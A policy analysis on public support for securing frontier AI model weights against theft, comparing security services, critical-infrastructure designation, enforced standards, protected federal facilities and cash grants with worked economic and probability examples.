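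The testing software has the most detailed results. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program* (2025) reports that the software ran for 20,000 hours at 200 contractors and found 50,000 vulnerabilities, about 250 per company. The companies dealt with more than 70 percent of them. At one research company, the software reached more than three million files in five minutes, including some about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. The program's supplier planned to expand it to 1,000 contractors in 2025.

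These figures cover flaws and blocked connections, and nobody has published an estimate of how many thefts the services prevented. The customers also differ from AI developers. About 80 percent of defense contractors are small businesses, often with hardly any computer staff, so a free scan can help them a great deal. OpenAI or Google would learn less from the same software because they already employ people to run such tests, though they could still miss something basic. An NSA official told a 2025 security conference that Chinese hackers still prefer to break in through publicly known flaws that nobody has patched.

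### Proposals to make AI critical infrastructure

The government could open more of its services to AI companies by designating their industry as critical infrastructure, as it has 16 other sectors. On August 20, 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for this designation, with CISA as the lead agency. The proposal covers model weights, data centers, chips and the companies that develop models (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give these companies access, often free, to incident response, security software and threat intelligence tailored to the sector. It would also give them higher priority when agencies allocate limited staff.

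In a related proposal in June that covered only data centers, the American Security Project called for the government to set minimum physical and cyber security standards. It pointed out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Companies that host federal systems must, however, meet some physical security requirements.

Both proposals rest largely on the danger of an outage. If hospitals, banks and power companies depend on a few models, an attack on one data center could disrupt them all. Theft is a different problem, because customers can still use a model after it is stolen. A program designed to keep services running might spend its money on backup power and spare computers, which don't protect the weights from theft and may even require more copies of them.

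Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expected frontier models to get a status of this kind eventually, but predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. The space and cloud industries have asked for the label too. CISA would also take on a new sector after losing about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, written in June.

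### Voluntary help and enforced standards

A designation could bring services, standards or both, and RAND's study suggests that standards would do more. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security programs, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The programs got worse results when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance or ways to enforce it. NSPM-11's partnerships include no requirements for developers and no penalties for weak security. The White House also ordered baseline AI security practices within the same 120 days, but these are for the national security agencies rather than developers.

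The study then rated four approaches to AI security.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval required before federal agencies may use a developer's models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | Low | Light |

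These ratings are the researchers' judgments about programs that don't exist yet. Voluntary cooperation scores low partly because it helps only the firms that take part. That matters less in an industry with so few frontier developers, all of which have already volunteered for CAISI's tests. The harder problem is that a company can accept a free inspection and then ignore the recommendations that are expensive to carry out.

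RAND's enforced version would deal with that by requiring developers of the largest models to defend against states and letting a regulator punish those that don't. In its example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. After three months, a fine would reach about $460 million, roughly a quarter of what a three-month delay would cost at a one-gigawatt data center. A developer might prefer to pay, especially if fines were capped at a share of revenue, as the study suggests. The regulator's power to suspend training would be a much stronger threat.

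Enforcement also has weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues warn that officials may not understand the technology well enough to keep the rules current, and that companies may do only what the rules require. The two approaches can be combined. In RAND's enforced version, NSA or CISA red teams would test developers and send the results to the regulator. Developers would get the same expert help as under a voluntary program, but would find it harder to ignore the findings.

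### Why a developer might refuse

That link between testing and regulation is one reason a company might keep government testers out. Mitch and colleagues add that testers could see trade secrets or customers' private data, or disrupt the company's work. They suggest agreeing on limits beforehand and starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers work openly with the company's defenders.

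Developers have a particular reason to be careful with the NSA. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Sharing such models with the government before release is voluntary, and the order forbids a mandatory licensing system. But companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessment and may never learn the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A company might reasonably wonder whether anything the agency learned while securing the company's network would influence the director's decision. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

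The concern grew in December, when *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the agency's recent efforts to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA may have had good reasons for these efforts, since Anthropic and OpenAI had just found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. But a developer will share less with a security adviser that might also try to slow its research.

The dispute with Anthropic adds to the distrust. Nguyen described NSPM-11's offers of shared research and threat intelligence as incentives, with contract termination as the penalty. Yet cooperation can continue despite such a dispute. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally in August, under exceptions to the Pentagon's restrictions.

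### Scarce experts and weak buildings

If every developer accepted government red-team testing, the government would run short of testers. Military red teams have long had trouble keeping staff, and CISA's red team lost members in early 2025. If five developers each wanted one test a year as long as CISA's eight-month effort, the work would occupy three or four full teams all year, even with only one site per developer. Automated testing could save some of the labor on networks, but people would still have to test whether they can talk their way past a receptionist and search the walls for hidden microphones.

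Security advice also can't substitute for physical changes to a data center. If government specialists found stray copies of the weights, an employee with suspicious foreign contacts or a badly configured server, the developer could fix the problem within days or weeks, but unshielded walls and exposed cables would need an expensive retrofit. The American Security Project estimates that AI data centers need at least $2 billion more in cyber and physical defenses by 2030, far less than the tens of billions that Nevo expected full-scale SL5 facilities to cost.

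## Protected facilities compared with cash grants

Spending tens of billions of dollars on protected buildings would be hard to justify if a much smaller grant let developers buy the same protection themselves. Economists have long studied a similar choice in welfare policy, between giving poor families money and giving them food, housing and medical care. *Transfers in Cash and In Kind* (Currie and Gahvari, 2007) reviews the theory and evidence.

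### Why recipients prefer cash and givers may not

Suppose a family would spend $300 a month on food. If it gets $200 in food stamps, it can spend $200 of its own food money on something else, so the stamps are as good as cash. A family that would have spent only $100 on food ends up with more food than it wants and would rather have cash. No family does better with stamps than with the same amount of cash. This assumes that families can't sell the stamps, because a gift that people can resell works like cash.

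Currie and Gahvari concluded that governments give goods rather than cash mainly because taxpayers care about what recipients consume. In one of their numerical examples, a poor person has 100 to spend and splits it equally between ordinary goods and a good that the rich want the poor to have. A cash gift of 125 raises consumption of the favored good from 50 to 112.5. A gift of 125 in the good itself raises it to 125, because the recipient stops buying the good and spends the whole 100 on other things. The gift in kind raises consumption of the favored good more, as the givers wanted, but 50 of the 125 only replaces what the recipient was already buying.

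American food programs show when giving goods has a different effect from giving cash. Food stamps are usually worth less than a family's food budget, and one study in the review found that they raised food spending by as much as the same amount of cash would. Some families had to spend more on food than they wanted, but they tended to spend the extra on things like soft drinks. A program that gives mothers and young children specific foods, worth about $35 a month, improved infant health, while a much larger cash program had no effect on birth weight.

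A security grant to a large developer would resemble food stamps, because it could replace money the company already budgets for security. Shielding for its server racks would be more like the food package if the company had not planned to buy any. The comparison is imperfect because the research covers households, which don't have shareholders or competitors, but a company can shift money between budgets at least as easily as a family can.

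### When aid in kind adds more security

Let *G* be the market value of protective equipment that the government gives a developer, and let *b* be the amount the developer would have spent on it anyway. Let *m* be the share of any spare money that the developer spends on security.

A cash grant of *G* adds *mG* to the developer's security. If the government gives equipment instead, and *G* is larger than *b*, the developer gains *G* − *b* in equipment it would not have bought. It also saves the *b* it would have spent, and puts *mb* of that into security. The gift adds (*G* − *b*) + *mb* in total, which exceeds the effect of cash by (1 − *m*)(*G* − *b*). If *G* is smaller than *b*, the developer cuts its own purchases by the full value of the gift, so the gift has the same effect as cash.

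For example, suppose the government gives $100 million worth of equipment to a developer that had planned to spend $60 million on it and puts a tenth of any spare money into security. The gift adds $46 million of security, while a cash grant of the same size adds $10 million. The government may choose less wisely than the developer would, but even if each dollar added by the gift did only a quarter as much good, the gift would still do slightly more good than the grant. If the developer had planned to spend $150 million on the equipment, the gift and the grant would each add $10 million.

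The government can't observe *b*, and a developer seeking aid has a reason to say it planned to buy nothing. Evidence from housing programs can improve the government's guess. Currie and Gahvari cite an estimate that private builders put up two fewer homes for every three that the government provided. Another study found that conventional public housing did add to the supply of affordable homes, perhaps because private builders weren't interested in that market. It also found that subsidized housing for people with moderate incomes added less. By analogy, paying for SL3 measures would mostly replace purchases developers already plan to make. Aid toward SL5 would add more, because nobody builds to that standard commercially.

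Strict conditions can also help identify the developers that need protection. A Jamaican program gave schoolchildren a bland free lunch supplement, and poorer children were much more likely to take it. Similarly, a developer that only wanted cheap power would avoid a building with searches and escorts. But such screening is expensive, as the Jamaican supplement cost $400 a year to provide and households valued it at about $158. A developer with a dangerous model might also refuse the searches and escorts.

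### What money can't buy

If a company can't buy a form of protection at any price, *b* is zero and the gift can't replace planned spending. The table distinguishes between protections developers can buy and those only the government can provide.

| Input | Available on the market | Available only from the government |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Locks, fences, cameras, shielding | Advice based on secret knowledge of how spies plant devices |
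| Guards | Private guards | Armed protection under federal authority, defense against a foreign military |
| Staff | Security engineers, ordinary background checks | Clearances, searches of intelligence files |
| Technology | Commercial encryption, standard chip security | NSA-certified encryptors, some technology against tampering |
| Threat information | Reports from security firms | Classified intelligence |
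| Site | Private land | Federal land |

Aid is not valuable just because only the government can provide it. Federal land is one example, since private land with a good fence provides most of the same protection. By contrast, a company cannot buy a substitute for a warning that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its technicians.

Most of what only the government can supply, including vetting and encryptors, doesn't require a federal building. Even federal guards could protect a private data center if the law allowed it. The items in the right-hand column therefore mostly support providing the security services described earlier, and only weakly support moving the computers to federal sites.

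Technology may be the cheapest form of aid, because the public has already paid to develop it. Nevo noted that the government has held back some methods of protecting hardware against tampering, and proposed that agencies license or release relevant technology. Sharing a method would put its secrecy at risk, because foreign engineers might obtain a protected chip and learn how the method works.

### Five sites and one strong building

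The earlier example had one training cluster and one other copy of the weights. In this one, a developer keeps copies at five sites, and a foreign service has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from each in a given year. The table compares three uses of public money, with figures invented for illustration. The middle column assumes that the sites are independent, so a theft at one doesn't change the odds at the others. The last column assumes the opposite extreme, in which the sites share weaknesses and a spy who can steal from a well-protected site can also steal from every weaker one.

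| Use of the money | Yearly chance of theft, independent sites | Yearly chance of theft, shared weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 41% | 10% |
| Harden one site to 1% and leave four at 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Cut the risk at all five sites to 6% | 26.6% | 6% |
| Move every copy into one site with a 1% risk | 1% | 1% |

The middle column comes from multiplying the sites' chances of escaping theft. With no aid, all five escape with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance of at least one theft. Hardening one site lowers that chance to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9⁴, or 35 percent. Modest improvements at all five lower it to 1 − 0.94⁵, or 26.6 percent.

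One protected building therefore reduces risk less than modest improvements at all five sites if the other four copies stay where they are, and far more if those copies move into it. Moving only some of them can be enough. If three ordinary sites remain alongside the building, the total risk is 27.8 percent, slightly worse than with modest improvements everywhere. The total falls to 19.8 percent with two ordinary sites and 10.9 percent with one. If the sites share weaknesses, however, a single ordinary site keeps the total at 10 percent, so the building is better than the modest improvements only if every copy moves.

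Whether a developer can gather a model's copies in one place depends mostly on how it uses the model. A mass-market model has to run in many data centers, and the SL5 draft's limits on outgoing data would make it impractical to serve from one protected building. A model kept for the developer's own research could stay on one isolated network. Every model is kept in-house for a time before release, and the most dangerous ones may be kept there longest, so a protected building could hold a new model for its first months even if copies spread later. A thief would then have to wait for the release, by which time the developer might have a better model.

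Cost could still reverse the ranking. In the independent case, moving every copy to the protected building lowers the risk by 40 percentage points, and making modest improvements everywhere lowers it by 14.3, so the building is the better use of money only if it costs less than about 2.8 times as much as the improvements. The American Security Project's estimate of $2 billion for extra defenses at AI data centers is a tenth of $20 billion, the low end of Nevo's "tens of billions" for full-scale facilities.

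The two estimates are for different levels of protection, and neither includes the risks in the table. The ratio also depends on who buys the computers. If they make up two-thirds of the cost of a $20 billion facility and the developer pays for them, the public cost falls to about $6.7 billion, or 3.3 times that of the smaller program. That ratio is close enough to 2.8 that slightly different assumptions could change the answer.

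### The case for cash

A cash grant can help sooner than a new building. Congress would have to fund either one, but a developer with a grant could soon hire people to find and delete stray copies of the weights, replace badly configured access systems, or put guards on a loading dock. A building approved at the same time would take about two years to open, and the developer might have released several new models by then.

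Developers can also use cash to secure the sites they already have. One company's worst weakness may be a research office with too many visitors, while another's may be a cloud provider's management computers. A federal program that offers every company the same building will meet few of these needs. A developer can redirect the money if its weak point changes, but the government can do little with a half-used data center.

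Cash grants let researchers stay in the city where they live and let the commercial service keep running in the data centers it already uses. The developer also avoids depending on a federal landlord, a risk that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic exposed. If the government ended a grant, the developer would lose only money.

More spending doesn't necessarily produce more security if specialists are scarce. Currie and Gahvari describe an argument that shipping food to famine victims can be better than sending them cash, because cash raises the price of local food and shipments lower it. If five developers received grants in the same month and all tried to hire from the same few hundred experts, much of the money would go into higher salaries. The experts government agencies already have are busy, so agencies would add to the supply only if they trained new ones. Training more people could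 therefore be a better use of money than either grants or buildings.

### Budgets far larger than any grant

The main argument against cash grants is that the recipients already have the money. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. One day of that spending would cover the American Security Project's estimate of the cost of the extra defenses needed through 2030, and ten days would pay for a $20 billion facility. The plans include warehouses and ordinary cloud computers as well as AI, and two of the four companies matter here mainly because they host other developers' models.

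Anthropic is smaller, but it could also pay. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in liquidity at the end of September, including cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. Its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, or about $190 million a day, so a $2 billion grant would cover less than 11 days. The company has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, most of it for computing and infrastructure, and a $20 billion building would add about 2 percent to that.

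Executives under financial pressure may postpone a security project that earns nothing, even if their company has the money for it. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, was negative $42.4 billion over the past year. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after disappointing results.

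A cash grant would change an AI developer's decision only if its conditions affected the project. A grant that reimbursed security spending could pay for improvements Anthropic already plans to make and leave the company with more money for chips. Auditors would find that the company had spent every grant dollar on security, as the rules required, but the model weights would be no safer than under the original plan.

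The government could avoid some of this waste by offering a fixed sum to any developer whose defenses withstood a test by government red teams, or by covering part of any increase in a developer's security spending over the previous year. A prize of $50 million would mean little to a company with Anthropic's budget, though it might help a chief security officer win an internal argument for stronger defenses. Paying for increases in spending might lead a company to delay purchases so that its increase looked larger.

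Grants make more sense for organizations with less money. A small supplier of cooling equipment may be unable to afford secure remote access, and its weak connection can endanger a customer worth hundreds of billions. Grants could also fund research. If one company developed a tamper-resistant case for AI chips, its rivals would benefit too, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it. Nevo wanted the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to fund such hardware, or develop it with industry, to the point where companies could turn it into products.

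### Whether the public should pay at all

Nevo argued that developers will underinvest in security however rich they are, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage. The rest falls on others, which economists call an externality. In his example, a foreign state hides a backdoor in a company's AI system and saves it for a war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the backdoor. Competition makes this worse, as IFP pointed out in its case for special compute zones.

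An invented example shows how large a subsidy this could justify. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $15 billion. New controls costing $300 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points, saving the developer an expected $100 million a year and everyone else $300 million. The total savings exceed the cost, but the developer won't buy the controls because it would lose $200 million a year. A subsidy slightly above $200 million a year would make them worth buying. If the government paid the full $300 million, it would give the developer $100 million for protecting its own property.

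But the externality doesn't by itself show that the public should pay. A law requiring the controls would produce the same security, and the developer and its customers would pay for it. If the law applied to every frontier developer, adopting the controls would also no longer put a company at a disadvantage against domestic competitors. The government more often requires factories to clean up their waste than pays them to do it, and it isn't obvious why developers with hundreds of billions to spend should be treated more gently.

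Some people doubt that the government needs to do anything, a view that Mitch and colleagues describe and then answer. They argue that developers already have commercial and reputational reasons to protect their models and employ capable engineers, and that several have published plans to strengthen security as their models improve. Strict requirements could slow developers down while Chinese rivals face no such rules, and could keep smaller companies out of the market.

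The counterargument in the same study is that competition may push developers to cut corners, and that former employees have described lax security. The published plans aren't binding and vary by company. Mitch and colleagues thought the choice might depend on how dangerous policymakers believe AI to be, since there was little precedent for a private company's security failure causing great public harm through AI. They cite a 2023 interview in which Meta's then chief AI scientist called such fears "preposterously ridiculous." That position is harder to defend now that unreleased models have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet.

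Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to host more AI data centers but advise governments not to use "scarce public funds on a lucrative industry." They object to energy subsidies, tax cuts and similar spending rather than security aid, but their reasoning applies to any grant for something a developer can easily afford. It applies much less to intelligence warnings and clearances, which developers cannot buy.

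Promising future aid can also do harm. Currie and Gahvari discuss the "Samaritan's dilemma," in which people who expect a rescue do less to avoid needing one. A developer that counted on moving a dangerous model into one of Nevo's pilot facilities in an emergency might spend less on its own defenses, leaving the model poorly protected in the weeks before the move. The government could reduce this risk by charging for emergency space or reserving it for developers that had already reached a stated security level.

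Nevo responded to the worry about slowing American companies by proposing to prepare the tools for SL5 without requiring anyone to use them yet. Research, designs and pilot buildings would give the country the option of imposing strict security later. This is the strongest argument for spending some public money now, because a company has little reason to pay for an option that mainly benefits the country. The argument is much stronger for prototypes than for full-scale buildings, which cost far more and contain chips that soon go out of date.

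### Putting a value on help in kind

Unlike a cash grant, help in kind has no single obvious price, because what the public gives up may differ greatly from what the developer gains. In a hypothetical package for a one-gigawatt data center on federal land, the developer pays no rent, gets its permits three months sooner, and receives federal guards and a building with shielding and other protective construction.

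| Part of the package | Cost to the public | Worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 acres, rent-free | $20 million | $20 million |
| Permits three months sooner | Close to zero | $1.8 billion |
| Twenty guard posts for ten years | $140 million | $70 million |
| Shielding and other protective construction | $500 million | Nothing |
| Total | $660 million | About $1.9 billion |

Only the value of the three months comes from a source, the estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a three-month delay, scaled up to one gigawatt. The other figures are illustrative. The land entry assumes a price of $50,000 an acre and treats free use for the life of the project as equal to that price. If the tenant pays rent, the aid is only the difference between that rent and the market rate.

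Guarding one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $700,000 at an assumed $80 an hour. The developer in the example would have staffed ten posts itself, so ten of the twenty federal posts save it money and the other ten add protection. The construction figure covers only the extra cost of the protective features. If the government also paid for the ordinary parts of the building, it would be subsidizing the business, because the developer would have needed a building anyway.

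In this example, extra security accounts for $570 million of the $660 million public cost, and the developer values it at nothing. If free to choose, the developer would take the land and early permits but not the shielding and extra guards. The leases the Energy Department now offers are close to that choice. If the government instead made the protective construction a condition of the early permits, the developer could pay the $500 million itself and still be much better off.

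Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest a similar bargain, with quick reviews for data centers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. Security could be another condition. They estimate that a one-year delay would cost a US data center more than even a doubling of electricity prices would, which gives some idea of how much a developer would accept in exchange for time. But the government has to be able to save the developer that time. A lease on federal land can require an environmental review that private land would not need, and if shielding delays the opening by a month, the developer loses a third of the three months.

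Security services are harder to price. Ten government testers working for eight months might cost $2 million in salaries, assuming $25,000 each per month. The real cost is higher, because they could have spent that time testing systems at a federal agency or a power company. A classified warning has no market price, so its value has to be estimated from the harm it prevents. If a theft would cost the country $20 billion in total, a service that lowers the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $200 million a year. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the service is worth $20 million a year, which is ten times the testers' salaries.

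### Land, facility, services and cash side by side

The comparison below assumes that a protected facility is a building the government pays for and controls, and that the other forms of aid come with no special conditions.

| | Land | Protected facility | Security services | Cash grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About two years of construction after approval | Slowest, since it needs funding, pilots and construction | Weeks to months, if agencies have the staff | Small repairs within weeks of payment, large retrofits much later |
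| Coverage | One site, mostly its perimeter | Almost every layer, but only for copies that move in | All of a developer's sites, but no new walls or chips | Any site, as the developer chooses |
| Public cost | Close to zero, or negative | Tens of billions at full scale, less if developers buy the chips | A few million dollars per test, plus scarce experts' time | The full grant, much of which may replace planned spending |
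| Control | The developer runs the building on government land | The government or its contractor decides who enters | The developer keeps control but shows agencies its weaknesses | The developer keeps control |

Land costs the public least, but that matters little if the aid doesn't reduce theft. Services are the only form of aid that reaches all the copies at once and supplies things developers can't buy. In the example with five independent sites, services would only need to cut the risk at each site from 10 percent to about 8.3 percent to do as much good as hardening one site to 1 percent.

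A protected facility designed for SL5 could add protections that services can't, such as shielding and barriers that stop a well-placed employee from walking up to a rack. It would be most valuable while a developer has a very capable model that it hasn't yet released. Outside that period, the government would be paying to guard one of many copies of the model.

A developer will put its best model in a government building only if it trusts the government not to interfere, and agencies will take responsibility for the model only if they can decide who enters. These conditions tend to conflict. Cash grants avoid this problem, but they give the government no way to check what happens at the developer's own sites unless they include a right to inspect them.

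Any of these forms of aid can also fail because few developers sign up. Currie and Gahvari found that the effort of applying keeps many eligible people out of welfare programs. When the United States made more children eligible for public health insurance, as few as 8 to 14 percent of them enrolled, by some estimates. Almost everyone over 65 has the optional part of Medicare, despite its premium, because people have to file a form to decline it.

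The government could offer its security services in the same way. It could enroll every frontier developer automatically in threat warnings and yearly red-team tests, and let any company decline in writing with an executive's signature. Few executives would want a signed refusal on record after a theft. Moving models into a protected building can't happen by default, because someone at the company has to decide to move the computers.
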